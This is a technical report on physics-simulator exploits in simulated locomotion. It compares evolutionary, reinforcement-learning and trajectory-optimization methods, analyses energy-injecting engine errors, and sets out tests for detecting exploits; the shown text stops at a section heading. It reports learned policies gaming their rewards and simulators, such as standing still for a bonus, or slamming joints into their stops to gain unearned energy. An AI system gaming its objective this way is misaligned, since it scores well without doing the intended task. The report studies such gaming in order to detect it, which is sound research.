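# Physics-simulator exploits in locomotion: evolved creatures, policy gradients and trajectory optimization compared

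## The simulated bodies, the optimizers and what counts as an exploit

Researchers in robotics, computer animation and artificial life often use simulation to work out how a body could walk or run. They describe the body as rigid parts with motors at the joints, and software called a physics engine computes, in small time steps, how the parts move and collide. A search program, or optimizer, tries out motor commands, controllers or whole bodies and keeps whatever scores best, usually on speed or distance. Physics engines are approximate, so some motions score well only because of errors in the simulation. These motions are called simulator exploits.

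Optimizers search in very different ways, and whether they exploit the same simulator errors is an open question. If they do, an exploit found with one optimizer is a warning that others may find it too. Otherwise, a simulator that has worked well with one method for years may still fail with the next. There are many anecdotes but few comparisons of two optimizers in the same environment.

### One time step of a physics engine

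MuJoCo, an engine that many locomotion benchmarks use, makes a convenient example because its developers document it closely. In MuJoCo's *Computation*, the manual chapter on the engine's mathematics, they write the law of motion as

M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

M is the body's inertia, and a is the acceleration of its joints. The term c combines gravity with the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, and τ is the forces from motors, springs and dampers. The term f is the forces from contacts and other constraints, and the matrix Jᵀ converts them into forces at the joints.

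At the start of a step the engine knows the joint positions q, the velocities v and the motor commands. MuJoCo first places every body part in space and lists the contacts. Each contact has a distance: positive while two solids are apart, zero when they touch, negative when they overlap (contact penetration). The engine then adds up the spring, gravity and motor forces, computes the acceleration the body would have if nothing constrained it, solves for f, and corrects the acceleration. Last comes the integrator, the rule that turns acceleration into motion over the time step h. A common one, semi-implicit Euler, is

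v(t+h) = v(t) + h · a(t)
q(t+h) = q(t) + h · v(t+h)

This treats the acceleration as constant for the whole step. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* gives a similar order for another engine: velocities, then constraints, then positions.

MuJoCo's contacts are soft by design, meaning that solids can sink into each other and a force then pushes them apart. A little penetration is therefore not proof of an error. The developers justify this design partly on physical grounds, because real materials deform too, and partly on computational grounds. Their soft model turns the contact problem into a convex optimization with a single solution, whereas the usual hard-contact model with friction leads to NP-hard problems, which many engines handle with poorly documented shortcuts. The same solver treats joint limits as frictionless contacts, so a force pushes back on a knee that bends past its stop,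 as it does on a foot that presses into the floor.

MuJoCo computes the same next state every time it is given the same full state and commands on the same version and hardware. A flaw that raised the score once will therefore raise it again if the body returns to exactly that state, which is what makes the flaw learnable. Returning to exactly that state is difficult because contacts amplify tiny differences.

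### The test bodies

Most of the comparisons use a few standard bodies. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with a long torso, Hopper is a single leg, and Walker2D is a pair of legs. All three move only in a vertical plane. Ant, which has four legs, and Humanoid, which has a torso, arms and legs, move in three dimensions. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a widely used library that includes MuJoCo versions of these bodies. PyBullet, a free alternative, has its own versions with different rewards.

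The table's entries for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid come from the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium documentation (*Half Cheetah*, *Hopper* and *Humanoid*), and the Humanoid's weights come from the foundation's *MO-Humanoid*. The entries for Walker2D (in MuJoCo) and Ant (in PyBullet) follow the experiments described in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2019).

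| Body | Motors | Reward for each command | What ends an episode early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | forward speed − 0.1 × squared commands | nothing |
| Hopper | 3 | forward speed + 1 − 0.001 × squared commands | torso at 0.7 m or lower, torso tilt of 0.2 rad or more, or another state value outside ±100 |
| Walker2D | 6 | forward speed + a constant for not falling − penalties | torso too low |
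| Ant | 8 | forward speed + 1 − costs for power, effort and joints at their limits | torso too low |
| Humanoid | 17 | 1.25 × forward speed + a bonus for staying up − 0.1 × squared commands | torso outside a height range |

An episode otherwise lasts 1000 commands. For HalfCheetah this is 50 simulated seconds, because each command covers five engine steps of 0.01 s. Its commands lie between −1 and 1, so the effort penalty is at most 0.6 per command. The return (the sum of rewards in one episode) is therefore roughly 1000 times the mean speed in metres per second, which makes absurd returns easy to spot on this body. Hopper's engine step is 0.002 s, a fifth as long, and a Hopper that stands still for the whole episode has a return of about 1000.

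HalfCheetah looks like the most permissive of these environments. Its engine step is coarser than Hopper's, its reward depends almost entirely on speed, and the episode continues even if the body lands on its back or its velocities become enormous. Hopper's limits on state values stop such runaway velocities, but its height range has no upper limit, so a leap of any height still counts as healthy. Humanoid's height range can have an upper limit. An example call in the documentation of TorchWM, a third-party library, sets the range from 1.0 to 2.0, with a bonus of 5 per step.

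By default, PyBullet starts each episode from nearly the same posture, drawing each joint angle at random between −0.1 and 0.1 (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020, *Learning to Locomote*). This small variation is unlikely to disrupt a motion that depends on precise timing.

### Six kinds of optimizer

The simulator flaws an optimizer can reach should depend on what it can vary, what information the simulator returns, and where randomness enters its search.

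Evolutionary algorithms for virtual creatures vary the body and the controller together. A genome describes the shapes of the parts, the joints between them and the control circuit. The algorithm simulates each creature, gives it a single fitness score, and fills the next generation with mutated and often recombined copies of the best. The first population and these genetic operators are random, but a creature's behaviour within one trial is usually deterministic. Because evolution can change the body's shape, it can produce limbs whose proportions happen to suit a flaw in the simulator. The other methods in this report normally work with a body the designer has fixed.

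An evolution strategy (ES) varies the parameters θ of a policy, the function, usually a neural network, that maps what the body senses to motor commands. Pagliuca and colleagues used OpenAI-ES, a version from 2017. At each iteration it draws n random vectors εᵢ from a Gaussian distribution, runs the simulator with parameters θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the perturbation, and records each return Fᵢ. It then moves θ along an estimate of the direction of improvement:

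g ≈ (1 / nσ) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

The simulator supplies only the totals Fᵢ. In these experiments, n was 40 for most bodies and 500 for the Humanoid. The policy was deterministic except for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 added to its actions, so the same parameters produced nearly the same movement from the same starting posture.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also adjusts a policy's parameters, but it explores by randomising the actions. The policy network outputs the centre of a Gaussian from which each motor command is drawn, and training adjusts the Gaussian's width along with the network's weights. PPO learns from sampled transitions, which record what the body sensed, what it did and what reward followed. After each batch (2048 steps in Pagliuca and colleagues' runs), it makes the actions that did better than expected more likely,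 while keeping the new policy close to the old one. It computes its gradient through the policy network, without access to the physics engine's equations.

SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. Reda and colleagues describe how this works in TD3, a close relative. The critic learns to match r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus a discounted prediction for the next state, and the policy shifts toward actions that the critic rates higher. SAC uses a random policy instead of TD3's deterministic one and adds a bonus for keeping the actions random. It stores old transitions and reuses them, so a single chance encounter with a flaw in the simulator can contribute to many updates. Here too, the gradient comes from a network's estimate of returns, and the physics engine supplies only samples.

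Sampling planners can search over sequences of motor commands without a policy network. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used one called PETS in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. It trains an ensemble of neural networks on recorded transitions to predict the next state. At each time step, it samples many command sequences over a short horizon, scores them with the learned networks, shifts the sampling distribution towards the best ones and repeats (the cross-entropy method). It then carries out the beginning of the best plan and plans again. The randomness comes from the sampled sequences and the choice of network from the ensemble. Other planners score sequences by running the physics engine itself. PETS, by contrast, can plan to exploit a flaw in the engine only once its networks predict the flaw's effect, and errors in the networks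 that the engine does not share can also mislead it.

Contact-implicit trajectory optimization works from the equations themselves. Its unknowns are the states, the motor commands and the contact forces at every instant of the motion, and a numerical solver adjusts all of them together. The law of motion has to link each instant to the next, and for every possible contact with gap φ and force λ the solver must satisfy

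φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, φ · λ = 0

which permits a force only where the gap has closed. The last condition is awkward for solvers. Practitioners often relax it, or admit virtual forces (non-physical contact forces, often acting at a distance) and then penalise them away. Gradients guide the search, and randomness typically enters through the initial guess, if at all. MuJoCo's developers describe a related method that takes the sequence of positions as the unknown, differentiates it to get velocities and accelerations, and runs the law of motion backwards to find the forces the motion would need. Nothing in that calculation rules out a force on the torso, where no motor sits, so the objective or an extra constraint has to exclude it.

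### Exploits, loopholes and lawful surprises

A strange gait with a high score isn't necessarily an exploit. It may be a reward loophole, which obeys the simulated physics but scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Or it may be a lawful surprise, which obeys the physics and does the job in a way nobody expected, as when a HalfCheetah flips over and moves quickly on its back.

Pagliuca and colleagues found both a loophole and an apparent exploit using the same optimizer, OpenAI-ES. Under PyBullet's default rewards, it mostly found postures in which Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant could stand still, collecting the bonus for staying upright and avoiding the penalties for moving. This was a loophole because standing still is physically realistic. The towers that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s, which covered ground by falling over, were also a loophole. When the researchers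 switched to rewards built around speed, the Humanoid pushed its joints past their limits for several steps and then reversed the motors, so that the motor torque and the physics engine's restoring torque added up and threw the body forward. The researchers call these jumps physically unrealistic.

That second case is probably an exploit. A real joint stop can also spring back, so if the simulated one returned only the energy that the motors had put into it, the leap would be physically possible for a body with springy joints. The researchers report the mechanism but not the energy balance that would settle the question.

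The case also shows that "correctly" in the definition has to refer to the exact motion of the body as the designer described it, with the same masses, motors, friction and joint stops. An impossibly strong motor makes a simulation a poor guide to a real robot, but a gait that relies on the motor is not exploiting an error in the physics. Mistakes in the scoring code also fall outside the definition. Before version 5, Gymnasium's Hopper gave its staying-up bonus even on steps when the body was unhealthy, and a motion that relied on that bonus would be a loophole. A gait can also move from one category to another. Zhang and colleagues' planner made HalfCheetah roll, which could pass for a lawful surprise until some runs became fast enough to overflow the simulator.

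Only exploits count as evidence on whether different optimizers take advantage of the same simulator flaws. Under the stock PyBullet rewards, PPO learned to walk much better than OpenAI-ES, which mostly stood still. This difference came from how the two optimizers responded to a reward, so classifying the standing as an exploit would wrongly suggest that they had taken advantage of different flaws.

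### Three versions of the question

The weakest version of the claim is that every optimizer exploits some flaw in some simulator. One well-documented case for each optimizer would establish it.

A stronger version of the claim is that every optimizer tends to exploit the same class of flaw, for example faulty contacts more often than faulty integration. Testing this requires counting cases for each optimizer, but a count of anecdotes depends on what people notice and report. They may post a video of a dramatic leap but miss a gait that gains a few per cent from a sloppy friction model.

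The strongest version of the claim is that every optimizer finds the same flaw in the same environment, meaning the same body, engine, time step and reward. Testing it requires many runs that differ only in the optimizer, because even repeated runs of one optimizer do not always find the same flaw. Only some of Zhang and colleagues' tuned agents learned to roll. A difference between PPO and SAC therefore means little until we know how often two PPO runs differ when they start from different seeds (the numbers that start the random generator). Contact-implicit optimizers usually solve their own discretised equations and never call the engine that the other methods use, so the claim can be tested for them only by replaying the finished motion in that engine.

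## Where a physics engine gives away speed or energy

A physics engine computes forces at separate instants and approximates what happens in between. Several of its errors come from that approximation, and their size depends largely on the product of the time step h and the frequency w at which part of the body, or its contact with the floor, can vibrate.

### Energy from the integrator

The simplest case is a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. It oscillates at w = √(k/m) radians per second, and its energy should stay constant. Suppose the engine uses explicit Euler, an integrator that moves the mass with the velocity it had at the start of the step:

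x(t+h) = x(t) + h · v(t)
v(t+h) = v(t) − h · w² · x(t)

The energy is proportional to v² + w²x². If we put the new values into that expression, the cross terms cancel and leave

E(t+h) = (1 + (wh)²) · E(t)

With w = 20 per second and h = 0.01 s, the energy grows by 4% a step and is about fifty times as large after one second. With h = 0.002 s, it grows by 0.16% a step and a little more than doubles in a second.

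Semi-implicit Euler differs from explicit Euler only in moving the mass with the new velocity, which removes the upward trend in energy when wh is below 2. The quantity v² + w²x² − w²h·x·v stays constant, and below that limit it keeps the true energy within bounds, about 10% either way when wh is 0.2. Above 2, the oscillation grows without limit. The same limit applies in MuJoCo to explicitly integrated springs, where the largest stable time step is roughly 2/w for the highest frequency in the model. MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler.

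That guarantee is for springs, not for gyroscopic forces, which act on spinning bodies and depend on velocity. If the engine integrates these forces explicitly, a fast-spinning body with unequal moments of inertia can gain energy and diverge. MuJoCo's recommended integrator, implicitfast, corrects for this only in free bodies with no joints attached, so the correction doesn't apply to a walking creature. One of MuJoCo's example models, a complicated pendulum, diverges quickly under the Euler and implicitfast integrators, loses energy under a third, and conserves it well under a fourth, the Runge-Kutta method. To benefit from these errors, a body has to whirl its limbs or tumble fast enough to turn through a significant angle in one timestep.

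Unearned energy can come from a damper as well as from the integrator. MuJoCo lets the user define nonlinear damping, and its compiler accepts some coefficients that make a damper add energy. A gait that uses energy from such a damper is not a simulator exploit, because the damper is part of the designed body.

### A foot that lands between two steps

Contact adds another error, because the engine checks for overlap only once per step. Suppose a 1 kg foot falling at 2 m/s just touches the floor at one check, when the contact force is still zero. At the next check, 0.01 s later, it is 2 cm deep. If the engine models contact as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the spring now holds ½kd² = 2 J. The spring did not slow the foot during the step, so the foot still has its 2 J of kinetic energy and the total has doubled. With a step of 0.002 s, the foot sinks 4 mm and the added energy is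 0.08 J.

The ratio of unpaid energy to kinetic energy is

½k(vh)² / ½mv² = kh²/m = (wh)²

which is the same quantity as before. The landing speed cancels out. A light foot on a stiff floor has the largest error, and an evolutionary algorithm that designs bodies is free to make the feet light.

This is a worst case that leaves out damping and gravity, treats the foot as a free mass, and assumes it arrives at the worst possible moment. The foot doesn't necessarily keep the energy, because that depends on what the integrator does while the spring pushes the foot back out. The table shows a complete bounce in several versions of this idealised model.

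| Integrator | Spring (N/m) | Time step (s) | Depth at first detection | Speed on leaving (m/s) | Energy on leaving (J) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| explicit Euler | 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 cm | 8.0 | 32 |
| explicit Euler | 10,000 | 0.002 | 4 mm | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| semi-implicit Euler | 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 cm | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| semi-implicit Euler | 14,400 | 0.01 | 2 cm | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| semi-implicit Euler | 14,400 | 0.01 | 1 cm | 1.7 | 1.4 |
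| semi-implicit Euler | 14,400 | 0.002 | 4 mm | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The energy balances in the third row only by coincidence. When wh is exactly 1, half an oscillation takes exactly three steps, and the integrator removes all the energy that late detection added. With the stiffer spring, half an oscillation no longer takes a whole number of steps. The foot then gains 55% in energy if it is 2 cm deep at first detection, and loses 29% if it is 1 cm deep. Under semi-implicit Euler, one such bounce can multiply the energy by at most 1/(1 − (wh)²/4). For the stiffer spring, this limit is a gain of 56% at the longer step and 1.5% at the shorter one.

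So every landing has to come at the right fraction of a time step. A deterministic controller could settle into a rhythm that achieves this. With random variation in timing, the body would gain on some landings and lose on others. Rapid vibration produces more landings per second, and some of the evolved soft robots described later do vibrate.

### What MuJoCo's soft contacts change

MuJoCo's default contacts are heavily damped, which removes most of this bounce. For a single contact, MuJoCo gives the approximate equation

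a₁ + d · (b·v + k·r) = (1 − d) · a₀

a₁ is the acceleration at the contact, a₀ is what it would be without a contact force, v is the speed of separation, and r is the distance between the surfaces, which is negative when they overlap. b and k are damping and stiffness per unit of mass. The impedance d, which MuJoCo keeps between 0.0001 and 0.9999, sets how strongly the contact resists. By default it rises from 0.9 at the surface to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm.

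Users normally set b and k through a time constant T (0.02 s by default) and a damping ratio (1 by default). With a damping ratio of 1 and at depths beyond 1 mm, d·b equals 2/T and d·k equals 1/T². If the impedance is constant, a body at rest sinks to a depth of a₀(1 − d)T², which is 0.2 mm under gravity with d = 0.95.

A simulated body sinks much deeper into the ground when it lands. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) simulated throws of a 10 cm cube in MuJoCo. With a stiffness of k = 2500, comparable to the default, the deepest penetration in a throw averaged 12 mm, and with k = 100 it averaged 40 mm. They note that real objects often deform too little to see.

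With MuJoCo's defaults and a 0.01 s step, the damping term gives the same foot, arriving 2 cm deep at 2 m/s, an upward acceleration of 200 m/s², enough on its own to stop it in exactly one step. The spring term adds 50 m/s², so after that step the foot moves upward at about 0.5 m/s with 0.12 J, compared with the 2 J it arrived with. This helps to explain why T should be at least twice the time step. With a shorter T, the damping alone would send the foot upward after one step, and with T below the time step the foot would leave faster than it arrived. MuJoCo enforces this minimum unless the user switches the safeguard off, and its default T equals the minimum for HalfCheetah's step. Users can also enter stiffness and damping directly, and with zero damping the contact becomes perfectly elastic, much like the springs in the table.

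Some weaknesses in the contact model remain even with damping. MuJoCo assumes that every surface has recovered its shape before the next contact. A real foot tapping on soft rubber would land in the dent it had just made, while the simulated foot gets the full push each time. Exploiting this requires very fast tapping. The engine also omits a velocity-dependent term from the contact calculation, because the term is hard to compute when the point and direction of contact are moving. The resulting error should be largest when a foot rolls or spins quickly while touching the floor.

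MuJoCo also estimates the inertia behind each contact from the body's initial posture, and uses that estimate to set the contact's softness. The estimate can be badly wrong for long chains of parts that have moved far from that posture. In severe cases the contact becomes almost infinitely hard and the simulation diverges. With a fixed body, an optimizer can cause this error only by contorting the body, while an evolutionary algorithm can also lengthen the chain. The diagexact option computes the inertia for the current posture instead.

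In September 2026 MuJoCo's developers added an integrator called discrete, which computes contact forces and motion together and keeps contact springs stable at any time step. But it adds damping, and the developers describe it as still under development.

### Overlapping bodies and joint stops

Many engines deal with overlap by giving the two bodies a velocity away from each other. In Baumgarte stabilization, a common version of this, the engine aims for a correction speed of

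v = β · depth / h

where β is the fraction of the overlap to remove in one step. With β = 0.2, a depth of 2 cm and a step of 0.01 s, the speed is 0.4 m/s. If the bodies keep that speed after they separate, the correction has become kinetic energy that no motor supplied.

To limit the energy this adds, engines cap the speed at which they push overlapping bodies apart, or keep that speed out of the bodies' momentum. Rapier's *integration parameters* include a default cap of 3.0, which is 3 m/s if the unit of length is a metre. A 1 kg part that kept all of that speed would have 4.5 J of kinetic energy, enough to rise 46 cm. PhysX has a similar cap, called the maximum depenetration velocity. Bullet's split impulse option moves the bodies apart without adding the correction to their ordinary velocity.

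To gain energy this way, a body has to get into deep overlap without using as much energy to get there. It could drive a foot into the floor within one time step, or wedge one limb into another where the opposing contact forces are weak. An evolved creature might start its trial in overlap if its genome places two parts in the same space and the engine checks them for collision.

Joint stops, which MuJoCo treats like contacts, have the same weakness. A knee turning at 20 radians per second can go 0.2 radians (11 degrees) past its stop in a 0.01 s step before the stop applies any torque. The motor meets no resistance from the stop over that distance, yet the restoring torque depends on the full overshoot. A body can therefore gain energy by slamming the joint into the stop and then reversing the motor, as the PyBullet Humanoid appears to have done.

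### Friction errors and unfinished solutions

Friction with a fixed floor should only remove energy, but errors in friction can still help a body move by giving it grip that real friction would not provide. In the standard model, friction can be as large as μ times the normal force in any direction along the floor, so the allowed contact forces form a cone. By default, MuJoCo replaces the cone with a four-sided pyramid, although its developers say the cone is closer to physical reality. The pyramid allows full friction along its edges, but only 71% of it halfway between neighboring edges. Genesis, another simulator, also uses a pyramid, and its *Rigid Collision Resolution* acknowledges that friction then depends slightly on direction.

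A body could use the difference in grip by pushing along an edge direction, where grip is strongest, and dragging its foot back along a diagonal, though it would have to weave a little. The planar bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D) slide along a single line, so they can't choose a direction.

Soft contacts also let a planted foot creep. In MuJoCo's soft friction, resistance depends on how fast the foot slides and not on how far it has moved, so nothing pulls the foot back to where it was. The effect is easy to calculate with the smooth friction formula in *A Smooth Analytical Formulation of Collision Detection and Rigid Body Dynamics* (Beker, Gürtler and colleagues, 2025). Friction is μ times the normal force times v/√(v² + v_s²), where v is the sliding speed and v_s is a small constant. A foot at rest gets no friction, and it has to slide at 0.58 v_s to get half the maximum. A body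 can gain distance by leaning so that the creep carries it forward. The paper uses smooth formulas to give the simulator usable gradients. Its normal force is slightly positive even before two surfaces touch, and so is related to the virtual forces discussed later with trajectory optimizers.

Another source of error is that the engine finds contact forces by repeated approximation and usually stops early to save time. According to MuJoCo's documentation, ten sweeps of a common method, projected Gauss-Seidel, give practically exact forces for typical robot models. The method converges more slowly when heavy and light parts interact, and Algoryx's *Creating stable simulations*, a guide to another engine, also warns about large mass ratios in iterative solvers. Because Gauss-Seidel updates forces one after another, it can produce lopsided forces on a symmetrical body. MuJoCo has an optional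 check that works backwards from the computed motion to the forces and records any mismatch.

To exploit solver error, a body needs a posture or shape in which the solver converges badly, such as a heavy torso on tiny feet or many contacts at once. The leftover error must also push the body in a useful direction. With a fixed body, an optimizer can only search for such a posture, whereas evolution can also change the masses.

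Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe this failure in creatures they evolved in 1999 and 2000. They used the MathEngine physics engine with a coarse step, generally 0.05 s. Some creatures moved with forces too large for the engine to resolve at that step. The solver failed to converge, the integrator produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew apart in random directions. Taylor and Massey aborted a creature's simulation when it triggered too many engine warnings or reached extreme velocities. They expected any evolutionary search to run into such weaknesses almost inevitably, and still did after working with other engines, including Havok. Parts that scatter at random do not make a repeatable gait, but they could still score well in a short trial that rewards distance.

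Speed settings in newer simulators involve a similar compromise. Isaac Sim's *Solver Transitioning* describes an option that runs part of the contact solver in parallel. This is faster but somewhat less stable, and the guide recommends about 50% more iterations in that part of the solver to compensate. Two experiments with the same body and time step can therefore differ in how much solver error an optimizer can exploit.

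### Missed collisions and overflow

A fast limb can pass through another if the two don't overlap at any moment when the engine checks for contact. Two limbs, each 2 cm thick and closing at 5 m/s, move 5 cm relative to each other in a 0.01 s step, which is more than their combined thickness. Some engines guard against this with continuous collision detection, which looks for contacts along the path between two checks. Rapier by default allows one extra subdivision of the time step for this purpose, and setting that number to zero turns continuous collision detection off.

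Other collisions go undetected by design. MuJoCo normally ignores contacts between directly attached parts so that joints do not jam. A leg could therefore swing through its own hip and turn like a wheel if its joint has no limits, which saves the effort of swinging the leg back. Whether this is an exploit depends on whether the designer meant the leg and hip to be solid to each other. For collisions, MuJoCo also replaces any hollow or notched mesh with its convex hull, the shape that a tight wrapping would have.

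Overflow happens when one of the other errors compounds. If every step or landing adds a few per cent of energy, speeds grow exponentially until the numbers are too large to use. MuJoCo checks positions, velocities and accelerations for invalid or unacceptably large values, and when it finds one, it issues a warning and resets the body to its starting state. But speeds below the threshold still count towards the score. The rolling HalfCheetah that overflowed the simulator is an extreme case.

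The reset can itself distort the score. An environment that calculates speed from the change in position would record a sudden jump back to the start, which would heavily penalize a body that had flown forwards and heavily reward one that had flown backwards. To exploit a compounding error, an optimizer only has to find a motion in which the gain per cycle exceeds the losses.

### What comparisons of engines have measured

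The comparison that robotics researchers know best, *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015), ran the same models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. It measured integration error through self-consistency, meaning how well an engine's results agree with its own results at a finer time step. It concluded that each engine did best on the kind of system it was built for. MuJoCo won the robotics tests, and the gaming engines won the gaming tests, with no clear leader among them. Todorov created MuJoCo, so the test was not independent. The conclusion is still worrying for anyone who runs an optimizer, because an optimizer can push a robot into motions that the engine's developers never had in mind.

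A later benchmark by Kang and Hwangbo tests energy more directly. It compares Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo and DART with RaiSim, which Kang and Hwangbo disclose is their own engine. One test follows the energy of 666 elastic balls, and two others track the energy and momentum of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The ANYmal tests are closer to locomotion because balls cannot reveal errors in a jointed body. *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* compares Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE on whether small changes at the start lead to predictable changes in the outcome. An engine could do well on that test and still add energy consistently, and a consistent error is easier for an optimizer to learn than an erratic one.

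Several current GPU simulators share MuJoCo's contact model. Newton can run simulations with MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version of MuJoCo, as Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes soft constraints that follow MuJoCo's parameters. An exploit that depends on soft contact in MuJoCo therefore has a fair chance of working in all of these simulators, so a gait's success in several of them is weak evidence that it is physically sound.

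Newton handles surfaces and joint limits differently. If the user gives no positive stiffness and damping for a surface, Newton uses MuJoCo's default time constant and damping ratio. For joint limits, it passes stiffness and damping on directly. Because there is then no time constant, the rule that it must be at least twice the time step doesn't apply, and a very stiff, lightly damped joint stop could bounce in Newton even where the floor does not. There appear to be no published measurements of energy and momentum drift in MuJoCo Warp, Newton and Genesis, so it is not yet known whether the move to GPUs has made these errors larger or smaller.

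## How to tell an exploit from a surprising but lawful gait

No single test reliably separates an exploit from a surprising but lawful gait, because any test can pass an exploit or fail a lawful gait. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Running an ordinary gait for the same body through the same tests provides a useful control. If the control also fails, the problem is probably in the set-up.

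### Watch the motion

Watching a video of the gait takes minutes and catches crude exploits, such as feet that sink into the floor, limbs that pass through each other, or a body that shoots upwards without crouching first. It tends to miss slow gains, like those from a creeping foot, and very fast events, since a video at 30 frames a second shows only about one in seventeen of Hopper's physics steps.

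*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a physically implausible event in a test of robot arms. A robot had placed a can in a basket when the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one 4 ms time step, though no part of the robot was touching it. The video showed the can flying out but not what launched it. People judge such events well once they know where to look. Five robotics engineers watched short clips centred on events that the researchers' software had flagged, and judged 37 of 40 physically implausible. They objected to none of the 20 difficult clips without such an event.

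Using an AI model to check clips for exploits seems risky. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, asked four vision-language models to rate clips of a walking humanoid for aesthetic quality, and all four tended to give higher ratings to jerkier clips (average correlation 0.66). The clips came from only two training set-ups, and the models rated looks rather than realism, but a model that favours jerky motion would be a poor filter for exploits.

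### Audit the energy

Over any stretch of the motion, the change in the body's mechanical energy should equal the work of everything that acts on it:

ΔE = W(motors) + W(dampers) + W(floor) + W(joint stops) + R

E includes kinetic energy, gravitational energy and the energy stored in the body's own springs. R is the remainder, including the integrator's error. A fixed floor and a passive joint stop can store energy briefly, but they can't supply any. If the stretch begins and ends with the feet in the air and the joints clear of their stops, the floor and joint-stop terms should each be zero or negative. A clearly positive value for either term, or for R, means energy injection.

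The motor term for each engine step is the torque times the step length times the average of the joint speeds before and after the step. Using only the later speed adds an error of ½ · τ · Δω · h. With a torque τ of 100 N m, a change in speed Δω of 2 radians per second and a step length h of 0.008 s, the error is 0.8 J in a single step.

Keeping the terms separate matters because energy lost in the dampers can easily hide energy gained at the floor. Such an audit would show whether the PyBullet Humanoid that threw itself forward off its joint stops was exploiting the simulator.

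Some exploits pass the audit because they add no energy. For example, a gait can be faster because a foot gets too much grip or a leg swings through its own hip. A small positive R doesn't prove an exploit, since every integrator makes some error. How much it matters depends on its size relative to the energy the gait uses per stride and to the control's R.

### Log depths and forces

The log should cover every engine step, because an event that lasts one step can fall between two motor commands. It should record penetration depth, contact forces and the restoring torques at the joint stops.

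Two checks on the log need no knowledge of the engine. The first is that contact depth should not grow in one step by more than the closing speed times the step length. The flying can failed this check. Across 99 such events in the same task, Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX suddenly reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm, although the can had moved less than 1 mm in that step. In the cases they traced, the colliding pieces were actually about 15 mm apart. A fixed threshold in the collision detection had mishandled small pieces of the basket's thin wall.

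The other check compares the average upward force from the floor with the body's weight. Over a whole number of strides of a steady gait, the two must be equal. If the force falls short, something outside the logged forces is holding the body up, for example a correction that moves overlapping bodies apart directly.

Logging the moments before the controller acts is also useful. In LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states had objects up to 37.7 mm inside the floor or table, and MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 m/s. The objects settled before the robot acted, so the scores barely changed. But if a creature started a trial overlapping the ground and its score counted distance from the first instant, it would get credit for any distance the push moved it.

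Harmless motions often produce odd log entries. When people checked flags from the researchers' detector on two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% were correct. Nineteen of one policy's successful episodes contained a real fault, but even those faults may not have decided the outcome. To show that a fault produced the gain, one has to remove it and rerun.

### Halve the time step and change the integrator

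If a time-stepping error drives a gait, the gait's advantage should usually shrink as the simulator's timestep gets shorter. Erez and colleagues used this self-consistency test on whole engines, and it can also be applied to a single gait. The policy must not be retrained, and each motor command must last as long as before, so the engine takes twice as many steps per command when the timestep is halved. If either condition is broken, the test changes the controller as well as the physics.

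Replaying the recorded motor commands at the shorter time step is a poor test, because even a lawful gait nearly always fails it. The shorter time step changes the foot's position very slightly, so the foot lands a little earlier or later. It may then stick where it slipped before, and the body leaves the ground at a slightly different angle. The next landing magnifies that difference, and within a few strides the recorded commands no longer match the body's posture.

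A small difference δ₀ between two motions typically grows as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · exp(λt)

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how fast neighbouring motions separate. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started a simulated walker under a SAC policy from postures that differed by 0.0005 degrees in torso angle. The motions diverged markedly after about 50 steps. If we suppose that they were 5 degrees apart by then, the difference had grown 10,000-fold and was doubling about every four steps. Halving the initial error would then postpone the divergence by only about four steps, so no practical time step will make two long trajectories agree.

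The walker's policy responded to the body's state throughout, so feedback doesn't remove the divergence, though it does keep the motion within bounds. In all the walker and cheetah tasks, Young and Pugeault found a positive λ for SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, but the sum of all the exponents was negative. In such a system, neighbouring motions separate but stay within the same region of postures and speeds. It therefore makes sense to compare average speeds and distributions of return. These comparisons need many episodes, because the tiny changes in starting posture also produced large differences in total reward.

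A trajectory optimizer often supplies only a command sequence, with no policy to respond to errors, so the comparison has to use short segments. One run at each timestep length starts from a logged state just before the suspicious event and lasts a few hundredths of a second. MuJoCo can restore its full state to do this. PhysX can't restore its state exactly when bodies are touching, and Zhou and colleagues saw restored motions drift by millimetres to centimetres. They instead rebuilt each episode from its seed, replayed the recorded motor inputs from the beginning, and switched on a single change 0.1 s before the event. Each replay matched the original bit for bit until that change.

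Changing the integrator while keeping the same time step helps locate the error. If a gain from whirling limbs disappears under the Runge-Kutta method, it probably came from errors in the original integrator.

A finer simulation doesn't always weaken an exploit. With Baumgarte stabilization, halving the time step doubles the separation speed for an overlap of fixed depth. More solver iterations can also make an exploit stronger. When Zhou and colleagues increased them in a test with the can placed in the basket and no robot, the typical speed at which PhysX threw the can out rose from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s. Some flaws, such as collisions that the engine ignores by design, don't depend on the step. A lawful policy may also lose some of its return because it learned its timing at the original step, which is why the control gait matters here.

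### Run the policy in a second engine

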